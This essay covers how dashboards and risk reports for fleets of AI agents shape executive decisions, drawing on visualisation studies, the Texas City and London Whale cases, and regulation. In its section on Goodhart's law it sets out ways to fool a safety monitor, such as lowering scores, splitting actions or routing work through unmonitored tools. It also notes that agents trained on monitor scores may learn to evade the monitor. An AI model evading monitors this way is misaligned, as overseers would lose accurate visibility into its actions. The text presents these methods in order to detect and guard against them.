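Experiments on charts can show that a display changes decisions, but most participants are students or paid online volunteers with a few dollars at stake. Accident inquiries examine what real executives saw and did, but nobody can rerun the events with a different dashboard. Rodriguez (2011), in *Impact of BP Baker Report*, surveyed safety staff and decision makers in the chemical industry about how a major inquiry had affected their companies. Their answers can show what managers believe has changed, but not which display caused the change.

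Studies of people who oversee AI are small. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Langer and Baum, 2026) followed eight tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months, and found that interface design can support only some aspects of the work. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes how 14 people kept track of several coding agents at once. Five split their main screen among two to four sessions. They caught most changes in status, but the windows were so small that details were easy to miss.

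The closest thing to a direct test involves a public dashboard that grades AI models on safety (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*). Readers can switch between an average score and a worst-case score. To calculate the worst-case score, the software takes a model's lowest score across five altered versions of each test item, then averages these across all items. Switching to the worst case lowered the scores of 18 models by 14 to 37 points out of 100 and changed how some of them ranked.

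Some of that drop is unavoidable. A model that answered safely 90% of the time, whatever the version, would have an average score of 90. But it would answer all five versions of an item safely only 59% of the time, so its worst-case score would be 59. A reader who doesn't know this might mistake the gap for a hidden weakness in the model.

Emmerson and colleagues then asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard. Afterwards, 20 said they understood what the score represented, 14 how the choice between average and worst case could affect the ranking, and 10 what the score did not represent. The survey did not test whether they had understood correctly, or whether the worst-case view would have changed a decision.

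### A precise average can look like a safe bet

Experiments with simpler charts do measure decisions. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (2020), Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman asked 2,400 online participants to imagine competing for 250 "Ice Dollars" by sliding a boulder further than an equally skilled opponent. Participants could rent a better boulder, which slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. But individual slides varied so much that the better boulder would win only 57% of the time.

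Everyone saw the two averages with one of two kinds of error bar. One kind showed how precisely the researchers knew each average, and extended about one metre either way. The other showed how much individual slides varied, and extended about 30 metres either way.

| Error bars on the chart | Average offer for the better boulder | Average estimate of the chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the average | 80 | 86% |
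| Spread of individual slides | 50 | 67% |
| Correct answer | 17.5, for someone neutral about risk | 57% |

Participants overestimated the better boulder with both charts, but by much more when they saw only the precision of the average. A caption describing both kinds of uncertainty narrowed the gap between the offers to 72 versus 54. In a second experiment, the researchers kept the narrow error bars but stretched the axis to cover the full range of individual slides. This lowered the average offer from 88 to 70, compared with 52 for people who saw the spread. So a caption or a wider axis helps, but not as much as showing the spread.

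*An illusion of predictability in scientific results* (Zhang, Heck and colleagues, 2023) reports three randomised experiments in which even experts confused a precise average with predictable outcomes.

An executive could make the same mistake when choosing a model for the company's agents. Suppose the current model's mistakes cost $100,000 a month on average and a new model's cost $96,000. If monthly costs vary as much as the boulder slides did, the new model will be cheaper in only 57% of months. A chart of the averages with narrow error bars would make the new model look almost certain to save money every month. A large company that plans to use the model for years may reasonably care most about the average. The spread matters more if one bad month could do lasting damage.

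Many charts show no uncertainty. *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty* (2019) suggests that uncertainty can be hard to calculate and draw, and that chart makers may also want to keep readers from reaching different conclusions.

### Dots, intervals and very small chances

A quantile dotplot shows uncertainty as a small number of dots, each representing an equal share of the possible outcomes. With 20 dots, each represents a 5% chance, so a reader can estimate a probability by counting. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (Kale, Kay and Hullman, 2020) compared this design with three others. The 622 online participants estimated how often a fantasy sports team would score more points with a new player, then decided whether to pay for the player.

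| Display, without a line marking the average | Average error in the estimate |
|---|---|
| Quantile dotplot | 8.6 percentage points |
| Smooth curve | 12.4 |
| Animation of possible outcomes | 14.0 |
| 95% interval | 14.8 |

Dotplots led to the best estimates but did not always lead to the best decisions. When the distributions looked narrow on the chart, people made nearly unbiased decisions using either smooth curves without a line marking the average or dotplots with one. Across all four designs, adding the line increased decision bias by only about two percentage points, measured as a chance of winning.

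The width of the distributions on the chart had a larger effect. When the distributions looked wide, people bought the player even if the improvement in their chance of winning was about ten percentage points too small to justify the price, but there was almost no bias when they looked narrow. Most people seemed to judge by the distance between the two distributions. Of the 442 participants who gave a usable description of their method, 62% mentioned that distance but not the spread.

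These results concern symmetrical, bell-shaped outcomes, but a fleet's losses are distributed very differently. A plot with 20 dots will normally leave out a 1% chance of losing $50 million in a year, because each dot represents 5%. A plot with 100 dots would show it as one dot. The designer needs a separate line of text to show a 1-in-10,000 chance.

The wording of that text can also matter. Hofman and colleagues cite evidence that people often judge probabilities better as frequencies, such as 1 in 10, than as percentages. But Pighin (2023) found that writing the same chance as "1 in X" or with a larger first number, such as 1 in 200 or 5 in 1,000, affected whether people chose a certain loss or a gamble, even when the gamble was better on average. The effect vanished when the options differed more in value, so wording probably matters most in close decisions. A dashboard can avoid some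 of the problem by giving every chance out of the same number, such as a million actions.

### Colours and prominence

Many dashboards use traffic-light colours. The Winton Centre, a group at the University of Cambridge that studies how to communicate risk, found that colours in a risk matrix bias people towards changes that move a risk from one colour to another. This bias was most common among highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices. The centre recommends avoiding colour when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

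Suppose a dashboard marks any expected loss above $100,000 a year in red. One repair would reduce a risk from $105,000 to $95,000 and turn it amber. Another repair, at the same price, would reduce a risk from $900,000 to $400,000 and leave it red. The second prevents 50 times as much expected loss, but only the first changes a colour on the screen. An executive whose target is to have fewer red cells also has an incentive to choose the first repair.

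Even with the colours removed, nobody could meaningfully average the levels in a risk matrix. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices were not always better than plain text. Labelling the axes with values that multiply at each step, such as 0.1%, 1% and 10%, could help people understand the matrices.

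There is less evidence about the order and prominence of items. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tracked the eye movements of people playing a rescue game, with and without a chat panel in which a language model offered help. With the panel, people spent less time looking at the game, and novices relied on the advice more than experts did. The panel also provided new information, so the study did not test prominence alone. But the result is a reason to be careful about putting a chatbot or a written summary beside the figures, since executives may look at the figures less.

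### What agent dashboards put first

Product documentation can show what designers chose to make prominent, but not whether those choices lead to better decisions. In *AI Agent Risk Monitoring*, Dennis describes the opening screen of AgentMon, a product from the software company Codenotary. The example uses a demonstration fleet with artificial activity. A strip across the top shows 1,405 healthy agents, 432 with warnings and 6 that are down. The screen also prominently displays a governance score of 100, spending of $4,668 a day, and a risk score of 75 out of 100.

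The risk score is based on whether policies cover the agents, how many agents nobody has approved, whether sessions finish properly, and how many agents have taken risky actions. If it were a simple average of these four measures, a fleet could score 75 by getting 75 on each, or by getting 100 on the first three and zero on the last. An executive would need to respond very differently to these two fleets.

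AgentMon does show the four parts separately, and a user can get from a finding to the detailed record of an agent's work in two clicks. This helps someone who already suspects a problem, but an executive who sees a reassuring total may have no reason to click.

Other designs also emphasise progress and system health. *AlphaLab* (2026) describes a dashboard for agents that run research experiments. Its board sorts experiments into nine stages, from waiting to finished, and a table ranks them by performance. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes a dashboard for thousands of agents that shows system health, bottlenecks, unusual behaviour and where people most often have to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that developers largely judge agents by results such as speed and accuracy, and pay too little attention to what overseers need.

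Designers can also stop a good average from hiding a severe problem. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) rates agents on 12 kinds of risk. In one hypothetical case, an agent that answers questions averages 1.42, which would normally place it in the low-risk tier. But it scores 3 for access to sensitive data, which alone puts it in the high-risk tier.

### Day A and Day B on the screen

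Suppose a fleet of 1,000 agents has a dashboard like these, and each agent takes 1,000 actions a day. The fleet score is 100 × (1 − average risk score), rounded to a whole number. An agent is "healthy" if its average risk score is below 1%. On Day A, ten actions score 0.2 and the rest are almost harmless, while on Day B every action has the same tiny score.

| Item on the screen | Day A | Day B |
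|---|---|---|
| Fleet score | 100 out of 100 | 100 out of 100 |
| Healthy agents, judged by average score | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Healthy agents, if one score above 10% triggers a warning | 990 to 999 | 1,000 |
| Actions with a score above 10% | 10 | 0 |

An executive who saw only the first two rows could not tell the days apart. The second row would be the same even if one agent took all ten dangerous actions, because its average score would still be only 0.2%.

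The third row is better, but an executive could easily miss the warnings. In a fleet that already had 432 warnings, as Codenotary's demonstration did, ten more agents would raise the number to 442. The last row gives the executive a reason to ask what the ten actions were.

The word "healthy" can also mislead. In ordinary software monitoring, it means a program is running without errors, so an agent that successfully deletes the wrong table counts as healthy. If six other agents crashed on Day A, the most alarming figure on the screen would probably be "6 down", even though a crashed agent can't take further actions.

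### What people learn from quiet months

Executives also judge risk by the months when nothing went wrong. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how such experience affects choices. They gave 100 students choices between two options. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The others pressed buttons to sample outcomes as often as they liked, then made one choice for real money.

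| Choice | Chose the option with the rare outcome after reading the probabilities | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | 36% | 72% |
| Gain 3 for certain, or take an 80% chance of gaining 4 | 36% | 88% |
| Take a 25% chance of gaining 3, or a 2.5% chance of gaining 32 | 64% | 12% |

In the first and last rows, students who learned by sampling acted as if the rare outcome was less likely than it was. Compared with the other group, twice as many of them risked the large loss in the first row, and far fewer tried for the large gain in the last. Across all six problems in the experiment, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

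The students usually drew only about seven samples from each option. An outcome with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing in seven draws. Across all the problems, 78% of students saw the rare outcome less often than expected from its probability. Some researchers therefore attribute the result to small samples, not to how people think about rare events. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that sampling error is not the whole explanation.

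Small samples are a serious problem for executives. If a fleet has a 2% chance of a severe failure each month, there is a 62% chance that two years will pass without one. After 24 monthly reports with no severe failure, an executive may feel that the risk is close to zero.

The experiment has other limits. Each problem had only 25 students per group, the stakes were small, and "rare" meant a probability of up to 20%, far higher than the probability of most severe failures in a fleet of agents. No student both read the probabilities and sampled the outcomes, but an executive may read an estimate and also remember two years without a severe failure.

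The students' choices depended on what they had seen. When the rare outcome was bad, 92% of those who had seen it less often than expected chose the risky option, compared with 50% of those who had seen it at least as often as expected. A dashboard could therefore give executives more to learn from by including near misses and incidents at other companies, as long as it keeps them separate from the fleet's own incidents.

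### Texas City

The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City is a well-documented case of leaders watching the wrong measure. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting part of the refinery overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a vapour cloud, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that in July 2004, before the explosion, the refinery's managers told BP's head of refining that they had achieved a "best ever" rate of recordable injuries. This rate excludes deaths and mostly reflects common accidents such as falls, so it is a poor measure of process safety, which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions.

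Measures of process safety were getting worse. Incidents in which the refinery failed to contain its materials rose 52%, from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The completion rate for process safety repairs and other follow-up actions fell from 95% to 79% over the same period. A manager said the decline began after BP stopped using that rate to calculate bonuses.

BP's vice president for health and safety in refining said executives considered intervening further at Texas City but did not because injury rates had improved. This is unusually direct evidence that a measure affected a decision. On 17 March 2005, six days before the explosion, the refinery's leader told supervisors that safety performance that year "may be the best ever".

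BP also appointed an independent panel, chaired by former US Secretary of State James Baker. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) concluded that reliance on injury rates and a poor understanding of process safety had created "a false sense of confidence". It also found that BP combined safety data as it moved up the company, so the figures no longer showed each refinery separately by the time they reached the division that included refining. An executive who sees only fleet-wide figures for AI agents can similarly miss one dangerous team.

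According to the Chemical Safety Board, the operators also had problems with their displays. An instrument showed the liquid level falling while the tower was overfilling, and the control screen did not show clearly enough that far more liquid was entering the tower than leaving it.

### Would a better indicator have prevented it?

After a disaster, investigators can usually find some figure that had been getting worse, and it looks decisive in hindsight. The Baker panel noted that BP was "not alone" in using injury rates to measure process safety. It also found serious weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had this explosion. Leaks might have increased at other refineries without a disaster.

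However, some of the warnings had been written down before the explosion. A consultant's survey, which the refinery received in January 2005, found an "exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". In February, the refinery's health and safety manager wrote that "we are on the verge of something bigger happening". A business plan from 15 March included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months.

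The criticism of injury rates doesn't depend on hindsight, because BP had already been warned about them. After incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland, the British safety regulator concluded in a 2003 report that injury rates were not a reliable guide to the risk of a major accident.

It is much less certain that a better dashboard would have prevented the explosion, because executives might have responded to a chart of leaks as they did to the bad news they had already received. In February 2005, two senior executives attended a presentation about the refinery's poor equipment, budget cuts and pressure to put production before safety. BP had also ordered large budget cuts, and its bonuses rewarded financial results and low injury rates.

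An organisation that runs agents can protect itself against hindsight bias by deciding in advance which figures it will act on. For example, executives could agree to pause a deployment if there are more than five unauthorised payments in a month, or if reviewers miss more than half of the planted cases. A later inquiry could then check whether the figure crossed the limit and whether anyone acted, without guessing what the executives should have noticed.

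### When one dramatic case takes over

Executives can also give a rare event too much weight. Hertwig and colleagues explain that when people read a description of a gamble, they tend to choose as if small probabilities were larger than they are. A dashboard line about a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $50 million might therefore get more attention than its expected loss of $5,000 deserves. But executives may have good reasons to worry about a loss that could close the company, so a strong reaction isn't necessarily an error.

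There is less evidence on how executives respond to vivid accounts of single incidents. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery showed the company's senior executives photographs of people who had died in recent accidents there. The following month, they showed supervisors photographs of 23 workers killed at the refinery since 1974. Two of the three major accidents in 2004 had involved process safety, but the plans accompanying both presentations emphasised getting workers to follow rules.

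The photographs probably didn't cause that emphasis, because managers had adopted it months earlier, but they didn't lead managers to change it either. A shocking case can convince people that they must do something without showing them what to do. Similarly, the federal workplace safety regulator inspected the refinery several times before 2005, mainly in response to deaths, but did not identify the likelihood of a catastrophe.

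A dramatic case can also draw money away from more expensive routine problems. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a company $200,000 and makes the news, and similar mistakes happen about once every three years. The company's other agents make 60 small billing errors a day, at $50 each. The billing errors cost about $1.1 million a year, compared with about $67,000 a year for the dramatic mistakes. An executive who has read only about the dramatic mistake might spend the whole safety budget on preventing another. That could still be the right decision if the next one might cost $50 million, so the report also has to estimate how bad a similar mistake could be.

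An incident is hard to interpret without its denominator, the number of times the same thing could have gone wrong. Suppose an agent sends one customer's medical records to another. The story would be just as upsetting whether the fleet sent 2,000 emails containing medical records that month or two million. With 2,000 emails, the error rate is 1 in 2,000, and a tenfold expansion would lead to about ten such errors a month. With two million, the rate is 1,000 times lower.

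One incident also gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If it happened among 2,000 emails, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 360. Codenotary's demonstration screen lists an agent with a 20% error rate and helpfully shows that this is based on one failure in five calls. With so few calls, the true error rate could be below 1% or above 70%.

A dashboard can make a serious problem look trivial by dividing incidents by the wrong total. If the fleet took 30 million actions in a month, one misdirected email containing a medical record appears as one incident in 30 million, even though most of those actions could not have exposed a medical record. The executive needs to know how many emails could have exposed one.

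## What should a report on a fleet of agents contain?

A figure on a dashboard is useful only if someone has agreed what to do about it. The one-page report below applies this idea to Day A, when ten of a fleet's million scored actions each had a 20% chance of causing an incident. The design is based on reasoning and has not been tested, and no study shows that overseers make better decisions when they receive such a page.

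### One page for Day A

Suppose the fleet in the example belongs to a payments company. The agents have carried out all ten dangerous actions, but nobody knows yet which of them did harm.

- Seven deleted old database tables. The company can restore all seven from one backup, which has a 20% chance of being faulty. Without it, each table would cost $30,000 to rebuild.
- Two sent $50,000 each to accounts that agents had added the same day. The payments settle the next morning.
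- One emailed a file of customer records to an outside address. If the address is wrong, the company expects to pay $300,000 in penalties and other costs.

Another 1,000 actions changed the company's main ledger. Each had only a 1-in-10-million chance of going wrong, but a corrupted ledger would cost an estimated $20 million.

| Line | Day A | Decision agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Expected incidents | 2.1 (95% range 0 to 8) | Above 5: the risk owner tells executives that day |
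| Expected shortfall of the day's loss, worst 1% of outcomes | $760,000 ($570,000 to $1.6 million) | Above $1 million: executives review the permissions behind it |
| Largest single loss that permissions allow | $20 million (ledger) | Any increase: executives must approve it first |
| Ten worst actions | Described in words, with links to the logs | Reviewers open all ten that day |
| Actions scoring above 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% | 10, 10, 10 and 0 | More than 20 above 10%: pause low-priority agents |
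| Largest group with a common cause | 7 deletions, one backup | Five or more: the risk owner repairs or suspends the shared part |
| Monitor coverage | 1,000,000 of 1,010,000 actions | Below 99.5%: no new agents until someone explains the gap |
| Harmful actions the monitor probably missed | 0.2 (0.1 to 0.9) | Above 1: lower the alert threshold for high-stakes actions |
| Planted cases that reviewers caught | 28 of 40 (55% to 82%) | Below 50%: pause irreversible actions that depend on review |
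| Alert backlog | None unopened; longest wait 50 minutes | Wait above 30 minutes: slow the agents down |
| Overdue repairs | Backup test, 9 days late | More than 7 days: the risk owner explains the delay to executives |

The first three lines are within their limits, but the shared backup, the monitor's coverage, the longest wait and the late backup test are not. A page with only the headline figures would not have prompted any decision.

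The range for expected incidents depends on the backup that seven of the ten actions share. If all ten were independent, the 95% range would be 0 to 4. With the shared backup, there is an 80% chance of a few incidents at most and a 20% chance of seven or more. The page should include a sentence explaining this, because readers can't tell it from the range "0 to 8".

That range also depends on the 20% scores being exact. Suppose 10 of the last 50 actions with similar scores caused incidents. The true rate could then plausibly be between 11% and 33%, which would make the expected number of incidents between 1.2 and 3.4.

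The report gives three values for the expected shortfall because the ledger estimate is uncertain. Ignoring the ledger gives about $570,000, a $20 million loss gives $760,000, and a $100 million loss gives $1.6 million. An executive who sees all three knows how much of the figure is a guess. The ledger also has its own line because its actions score too low to appear in the list of the ten worst.

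Each entry in that list is a sentence or two. One might read: "An agent deleted the 2019 refunds table while speeding up a slow query. We can restore it only from Tuesday's backup, which nobody has tested." A language model can draft the entries, but the monitor's ranking should decide which cases appear, because a model writing a summary may omit a case.

To estimate misses, staff planted 20 harmful actions, and the monitor flagged 18, or 90%. If the flagged actions on Day A lead to two incidents, a monitor with that catch rate will have missed about 0.2 more incidents on average. With only 20 planted cases, the catch rate could be as low as 70%, and the number missed as high as 0.9. The estimate excludes the 10,000 actions that the monitor never read.

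### Extracts for three readers

A reviewer needs one case at a time. For one of the two payments, the extract gives the amount, the new account number, the different one on the invoice, the agent's previous steps and the time of settlement. The reviewer then cancels the payment or lets it go through. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that review becomes a formality when people see only the proposed action, without the reasoning and data behind it or its possible consequences. It also recommends a safe default, usually blocking the action, if nobody answers in time.

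AWS also advises against letting a language model make the final decision on which actions need approval, because the model may read the same malicious text as the agent and wrongly rate an action as low-risk. Fixed rules are harder to manipulate, so the payments company could have a reviewer check every payment above $25,000 to a new account, whatever its score.

The risk owner receives the whole page, with the figures broken down by team, tool and cause. The owner can then see that seven of the ten worst actions call for the same task, testing the backup. If the backup works, the company has removed 1.4 of the 2.1 expected incidents in an afternoon.

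The board's monthly extract has fewer figures and more explanation. It gives the expected shortfall with its range, the largest loss that permissions allow, a description of the month's worst incident or near miss, the share of planted cases that reviewers caught, and any decision that executives want from the board. It also states that the monitor did not read 1% of actions, because directors may otherwise assume that the other figures cover every action.

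### Limits that lead to a decision

Agreeing on a limit beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad figure, but too many limits cause false alarms. If a page has ten independent limits, and chance alone pushes each figure past its limit on 1% of days, at least one figure will cross its limit on almost 10% of days, or about 35 days a year. Executives who have to respond that often will soon stop taking the page seriously.

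How overseers respond to a figure should depend on how certain it is. An overdue backup test is a fact, so they can act on it directly. The number of missed actions is a rough estimate, so one bad day might justify only a larger sample. Pausing the fleet is disruptive enough to require either a confirmed severe incident or several days above the limit.

Each limit also needs a named person and a deadline. Executives should be able to override a limit, since no one can foresee every situation, but they should record the reason and an end date for the override.

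### When people are judged by the figures

Figures become less reliable once someone's bonus or budget depends on them. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

If the payments company rewards a team for having few actions above the 10% threshold, the team can get that number to zero on Day A without making anything safer.

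| What the team changes | Actions above the threshold | Expected incidents on the page | True expected incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The monitor's instructions, so that a 20% risk scores 9% | 0 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| The actions, by splitting each into 20 parts that score 1% | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The threshold, from 10% to 25% | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| The tool, to one that the monitor doesn't cover | 0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |

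Comparing scores with outcomes exposes the first trick. Over ten such days, the team would take 100 dangerous actions. The lowered scores predict nine incidents, but about 20 would happen. If the lowered scores were right and incidents were independent, the chance of 20 or more would be less than 1 in 1,000.

Actions split into smaller steps still count towards the total, provided that the monitor doesn't round their small scores down to zero. A changed threshold is easy to spot if the page always shows the same four thresholds. Work moved to a tool the monitor doesn't cover is the hardest to catch, because ten actions in a million barely change the coverage percentage. The risk owner therefore needs a list of what the agents can do through each uncovered tool, as well as the percentage.

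Agents can produce the same distortions without anyone intending it. If developers train a model to earn low risk scores, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of avoiding harm. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward or training signal that agents receive.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012 on credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, made the trades. Other traders called one of the office's London traders the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

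*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2013) reports that the bank's Chief Investment Office breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times between January and April 2012. In January, the office's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its limit for value at risk, a percentile of losses that banks used as their main measure of risk, and senior executives temporarily raised the limit. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new value-at-risk model, which roughly halved its reported risk.

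The breach ended, but trading did not slow down, and the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion by the end of March. In April, the bank reported that the office's value at risk had averaged $67 million for the quarter. In May, it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million.

In its report on the losses, JPMorgan's own Management Task Force (2013) found that staff ran the new model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates when its author had meant to divide by their average. The result was therefore half what it should have been, which made the market look calmer than it was. The task force also found some evidence that the bank's model reviewers had been under pressure to approve the model quickly.

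Work on the new model began in 2011, and staff believed that the old one overstated the risk, so the switch was not simply a trick to escape the limit. But even honest people can ask too few questions about a lower figure when they are over a limit and that figure would bring them back under it.

But another of the bank's measures estimated the portfolio's loss over a year at the 99.9% level, meaning a loss with about a 1-in-1,000 chance of being exceeded. Early in 2012, that estimate was about $6.3 billion. According to the Senate report, a risk manager in the office dismissed the results as "garbage". The eventual loss was almost the same size, though one match doesn't prove that the measure was accurate. The estimate may even have been too low, since a loss that large was supposed to be so rare. Having a tail measure didn't help the bank, because the people responsible didn't believe it.

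### How to change a measure

Several rules for a fleet of agents follow from this case:

- Run the old and new monitors on the same actions for at least a month, and print both results. Any difference then comes from the monitors, because the agents' actions are identical.
- Have someone approve the change who neither runs the agents nor benefits from a lower figure.
- Keep the old measure and its limit in force until outcomes support the new one. A new model should never be what ends a breach.
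- Put an expiry date on every raised limit, and tell the board how often the limits were breached or raised.
- If two measures differ by more than a factor of two, investigate before anyone dismisses the higher one.

Running two monitors costs more than running one. An organisation that wants to save money would do better to keep both monitors on all actions that could cause a large loss than to run the old one on a random tenth of actions. On Day A, that random sample would contain only about one of the ten dangerous actions. People can then label the cases where the monitors disagree most, which is the quickest way to find out which one is wrong.

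These rules also slow down genuine improvements. If a new monitor catches an attack that the old one misses, the organisation should start acting on the new monitor's alerts immediately, and only has to wait before relaxing anything.

### Checking the reviewers

The parts of the report about reviewers need as much protection as the parts about agents. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum review load for each person, risk level and period. They would track the age of the queue, approvals per hour, time per case, and how often reviewers escalate a case, override the system or catch a planted error. If the load exceeded the maximum, the organisation would have to slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. These options don't include raising the alert threshold, so a busy team can't shorten its queue by having the system flag fewer cases.

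On Day A, two reviewers have ten alerts, 40 randomly chosen unflagged actions and about four planted cases to check. At five minutes each, that takes 4.5 of their 12 available hours. Something other than workload, such as a gap between shifts, must therefore be causing the 50-minute wait, and overseers could not have learned this from the approval rate alone.

Some of these measures are easy to manipulate. A reviewer who has to spend two minutes on every case can leave the window open and do something else. Planted errors are a better test, as long as reviewers can't recognise them.

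Reid and colleagues also propose replaying past cases. People first examine a set of real cases with plenty of time, to establish the right answers. Reviewers then examine the same cases at their normal pace and workload. If the careful examination finds 18 harmful actions and the reviewers find 12, the difference shows how many they miss because of their pace and workload. In another exercise, reviewers reconstruct what happened in a finished piece of work, and someone measures how long they take and which steps they miss.

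Reviewers who find a problem need the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its access to a tool or reverse an action. Otherwise, even a high catch rate won't prevent harm. Reid and colleagues present all of these as options and do not measure how well they work.

### What the authorities ask for

Banking has the most detailed official guidance on combining risk figures for executives. The Basel Committee published 14 principles, known as BCBS 239, in January 2013. Under these principles, reports should compare risks with agreed limits, warn early of breaches, include forecasts and stress tests, and suit each recipient. Boards should know what the figures leave out. More senior readers can receive more condensed figures, but they then need more explanation in words. The principles also call for independent checks on how banks combine and report their data.

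Most of this suits a fleet of agents, and the page for Day A follows it closely. But none of the 14 principles specifies a tail measure. The Basel Committee doesn't require banks to express all their risks in one common measure, as long as it is clear how each system combines them. The Committee's requirement for expected shortfall is in its separate rules on capital.

Banks have found the principles hard to follow. The largest had until January 2016 to comply, but Kutler (2026), in *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete*, reports that only two of 31 major banks fully complied at the committee's 2023 review, and that no principle was fully in place at all of them. On a scale from 1 to 4, the banks' average score rose by only 0.03 between 2019 and 2022. The Basel Committee (2023) concluded that every bank had more work to do, either to reach full compliance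 or to keep it.

The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) reports that banks still struggle to trace figures back to their original data and to produce unplanned reports in a crisis, and that senior managers at some banks pay too little attention. An organisation with agents would face the same difficulties. For example, after an incident at another company, executives may ask how many of their own agents could do the same thing. Practising answering such questions in quiet months would show whether anyone can do it quickly.

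California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to requiring a report on an AI developer's own agents. Every three months by default, large developers of the most advanced models must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using those models internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't specify how to estimate the probability of a catastrophe or which statistic to report.

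The EU AI Act requires monitoring and incident reporting but sets no tail measure. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, must monitor how the systems perform after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Organisations that use these systems must also monitor them and keep their logs for at least six months. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most systems. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have also had to track and report serious incidents. Many coding or payment agents fall outside the Act's high-risk category.

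None of these rules specifies a tail measure, so each organisation has to choose its own, and outsiders will find it hard to compare the results. One company's expected shortfall might cover the worst 1% of days and another's the worst 5% of sessions. A regulator could set a single definition, but every company would then have the same figure to manipulate. Requiring plain descriptions of the worst cases alongside the common measure would reduce that risk.

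### Costs, privacy and small organisations

The page for Day A has 11 lines, and someone has to maintain the data behind each one. Reviewing the unflagged sample and the planted cases alone takes almost four hours a day. The company should drop any line that has not led to a decision, or could not plausibly lead to one. But it should be slow to drop lines about severe losses, because a limit that guards against a rare disaster may go years without being crossed.

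Describing the worst actions can expose private information. The email in the example contained customer records, and a report that quoted them would repeat the leak. Reviewers may need the original, but the board needs only the kind of data, the number of people affected and the recipient. AWS suggests keeping the full record behind the reviewer's normal login, or sending a link that soon expires.

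Small organisations lack the labelled cases they need to turn scores into probabilities. They can't easily use other organisations' incident rates either. Reid and colleagues point out that public databases mostly record incidents that have already become public, and that companies rarely share the failures they catch internally.

A firm with five agents can leave expected incidents and expected shortfall out of its first reports. The reports can still list the largest loss the agents' permissions allow, the tools its monitor doesn't cover and the day's ten highest-scoring actions, which take about 50 minutes to read. If the reader records whether each action was harmful, the firm will have 500 labelled cases after ten working weeks. These will show how often the highest-scoring actions are harmful, but not which harmful actions the monitor misses. In the meantime, the firm can limit payments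 to $500, which doesn't require any labels.
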